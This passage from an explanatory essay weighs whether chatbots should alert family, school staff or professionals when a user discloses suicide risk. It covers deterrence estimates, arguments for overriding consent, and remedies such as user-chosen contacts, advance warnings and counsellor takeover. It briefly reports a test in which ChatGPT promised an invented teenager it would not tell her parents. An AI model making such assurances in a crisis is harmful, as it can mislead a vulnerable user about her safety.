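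In a survey by Ajmani and colleagues, a third of respondents had turned to a chatbot because they feared that people would judge them, and about a quarter because they didn't want to burden anyone. The survey didn't ask about alerts, but an alert to a relative could bring about what these people were trying to avoid, so the possibility of one might drive some of them away from chatbots.

But the same survey shows that many of them did want help from people. After talking to the chatbot, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. The respondents had accepted an invitation from a mental health charity, and most were satisfied with the chatbot, so they probably had better experiences than most users. Only four said they were actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot, and none were under 18.

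The worked example, in which alerts helped 327 of 1,500 people at risk, gives a rough idea of how much deterrence would matter. Suppose some of the 1,500 stopped mentioning suicide to the chatbot, and each of them lost a 38% chance of going on to a professional or a peer, as in the survey. If all 1,500 stopped, 570 people would lose that help, and another 327 would lose the help that alerts would have brought. The losses would cancel out the benefit of alerts if about 36% stopped (327 ÷ (570 + 327)). If alerts arrived so rarely that they helped only 101 people, the threshold would be about 15%.

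These thresholds are probably too low, because some people who stop confiding in a chatbot would find help elsewhere. But some of the 327 would also have found help without an alert. A company could get a better estimate by introducing alerts for a random half of consenting adults and comparing how often the two groups mention suicide. It would also need to ask both groups, outside the chatbot, how they were doing, because people might mention suicide less often without being any safer.

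### The argument for overriding consent

There is a strong argument for a chatbot alerting a father when his daughter's life is in danger, even if she begs it not to, because death is permanent and most of the harm from an unwanted alert is not. She may be furious with him for years, but if the alert saves her life, she may later choose to forgive him.

She may also soon be glad that someone intervened. Suicidal crises often pass, and a clinician told Ajmani and colleagues that people often think about suicide and about getting help at the same time. In a 1978 study, Richard Seiden traced 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, many decades later. If most people who survive a crisis go on living, refusing to intervene gives more weight to a wish that may last a night than to what they would want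 for the rest of their lives.

A person's refusal to let a chatbot alert her family may come from the same despair that puts her at risk. Someone who thinks her family would be better off without her will naturally ask the chatbot not to worry them. If she is wrong about that, respecting her refusal means acting on a false belief that an alert might help to correct. The argument for an alert is stronger for a child, because her parents are responsible for keeping her safe and can't do so if nobody tells them she is at risk.

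Alerts can be worth sending even if most do no good. Suppose one alert in 1,000 prevents a death, and the other 999 people have an awkward or painful conversation they did not want. Many people, if asked while they were well, would accept that conversation to remove a one in 1,000 chance of dying. A company that reads an explicit plan and does nothing has also made a choice, which it would struggle to defend to the girl's parents afterwards.

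Confidentiality in mental health care has never been absolute, but York University's *Failed Mental Health App Highlights Pitfalls of Social Media* (2015) notes that there are few accepted reasons for breaking it. Imminent danger to life is usually one of them.

This argument seems right when the danger is immediate and the alert is likely to reduce it. It justifies getting help to the daughter against her wishes, but not necessarily from her father. If he is violent, the same concern for her life is a reason to tell someone else. The argument also doesn't justify telling him about her sexuality or letting a school punish her.

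This defence is also weaker for a general policy than for a single alert. Once a reviewer is reading the girl's suicide plan, alerting someone can't deter her from disclosing it. But a policy of alerting people affects what thousands of others are willing to write. If it silences enough of them, it could cause more deaths than it prevents, even if every alert is justified. This is a reason to override consent only in serious cases. For a passing dark thought, the expected benefit of an alert is much smaller, and the person's wishes should usually decide.

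### Ways to reduce the harm

Companies can reduce many of these harms without giving up on alerts, but each remedy fails for some people.

| Remedy | Main harm it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user chooses the contact in advance | An alert to someone the user fears | Relationships change, and some people have nobody to choose |
| The system tells the user before it alerts anyone | Surprise, and some false alarms | The user may deny the danger or act sooner |
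| The chatbot helps the user contact someone | Loss of control over what others learn | It may be too slow in an emergency |
| The alert goes to another adult | An alert to an abusive parent | The parent may find out |
| A professional takes over | Having no safe contact | It costs more, and may involve the police |

Letting people choose the recipient would have prevented the worst problem with Radar. But a boyfriend chosen as the contact may later be the cause of the crisis. The company could ask users every few months whether they still want the same contact, and let them change it quickly. Teenagers have less choice, because the parent who links the account becomes the recipient.

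Telling the user first can also catch mistakes. The school chatbot in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* asks the student whether it has understood the risk correctly. If the student confirms a serious problem, the chatbot alerts school staff while it asks how severe the risk is, helps the student write a safety plan, and directs them to a hotline. If the student says no, a clinician reads the conversation within 24 hours. That wait is reasonable for a misunderstood joke but slow for a student who is lying about a plan for tonight, so a company should review explicit threats immediately, whatever the user answers.

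Warning the user first gives them a chance to explain that the recipient is dangerous. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT told an invented teenager that it would not contact her parents, which a warning would have prevented. The main risk is that someone determined to die will close the app and act before help arrives. Reviewers could shorten or skip the warning in the most urgent cases, if the company had told users in advance that this might happen.

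The least intrusive remedy is to help users contact someone themselves. Ajmani and colleagues recommend *bridge conversations*, in which the chatbot helps the user identify a person to talk to and practise what to say. None of their respondents reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot kept suggesting it, and one became frustrated and went to sleep. Sending a sister a message drafted with the chatbot may feel more manageable than calling a hotline, and the user decides what to reveal. Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may not suit emergencies. They did not test it, so it is unclear how many users would send the message.

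For a teenager whose parents are unsafe, the company could alert an aunt, a teacher or a school counsellor instead. Many teenagers seem to have someone in mind. In King's trial of nominated supporters, a quarter of the teenagers chose no parent, even though their parents had to approve the choices. Requiring parental approval would defeat the purpose here, and so would showing the nomination in the parent's account settings. But if the company hid the nomination, some parents would reasonably object to a stranger learning about their child's crisis before they did. One compromise would be to let teenagers nominate only adults whom a school had already vetted.

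If none of the teenager's contacts is safe, the alert should go to a professional. A crisis counsellor could join the conversation, ask the teenager about the danger at home, and involve child protection services if necessary. This is better than sending the police by default, since counsellors can often help someone stay safe without them. The 988 Lifeline rarely involves emergency services, though people who choose to call are probably more willing to cooperate than those who asked a chatbot to tell no one.

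Professionals also need limits on how they use alerts. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, a paper on reviewing the ethics of AI research, gives the example of a tool that predicts suicide risk in high schools. Only counsellors could use it, and they would approach the student discreetly and could overrule the software. The school could not put the result in the student's official record or use it for discipline. Such rules would have protected the student whose school responded to an alert by suspending them, and they would cost almost nothing to adopt.
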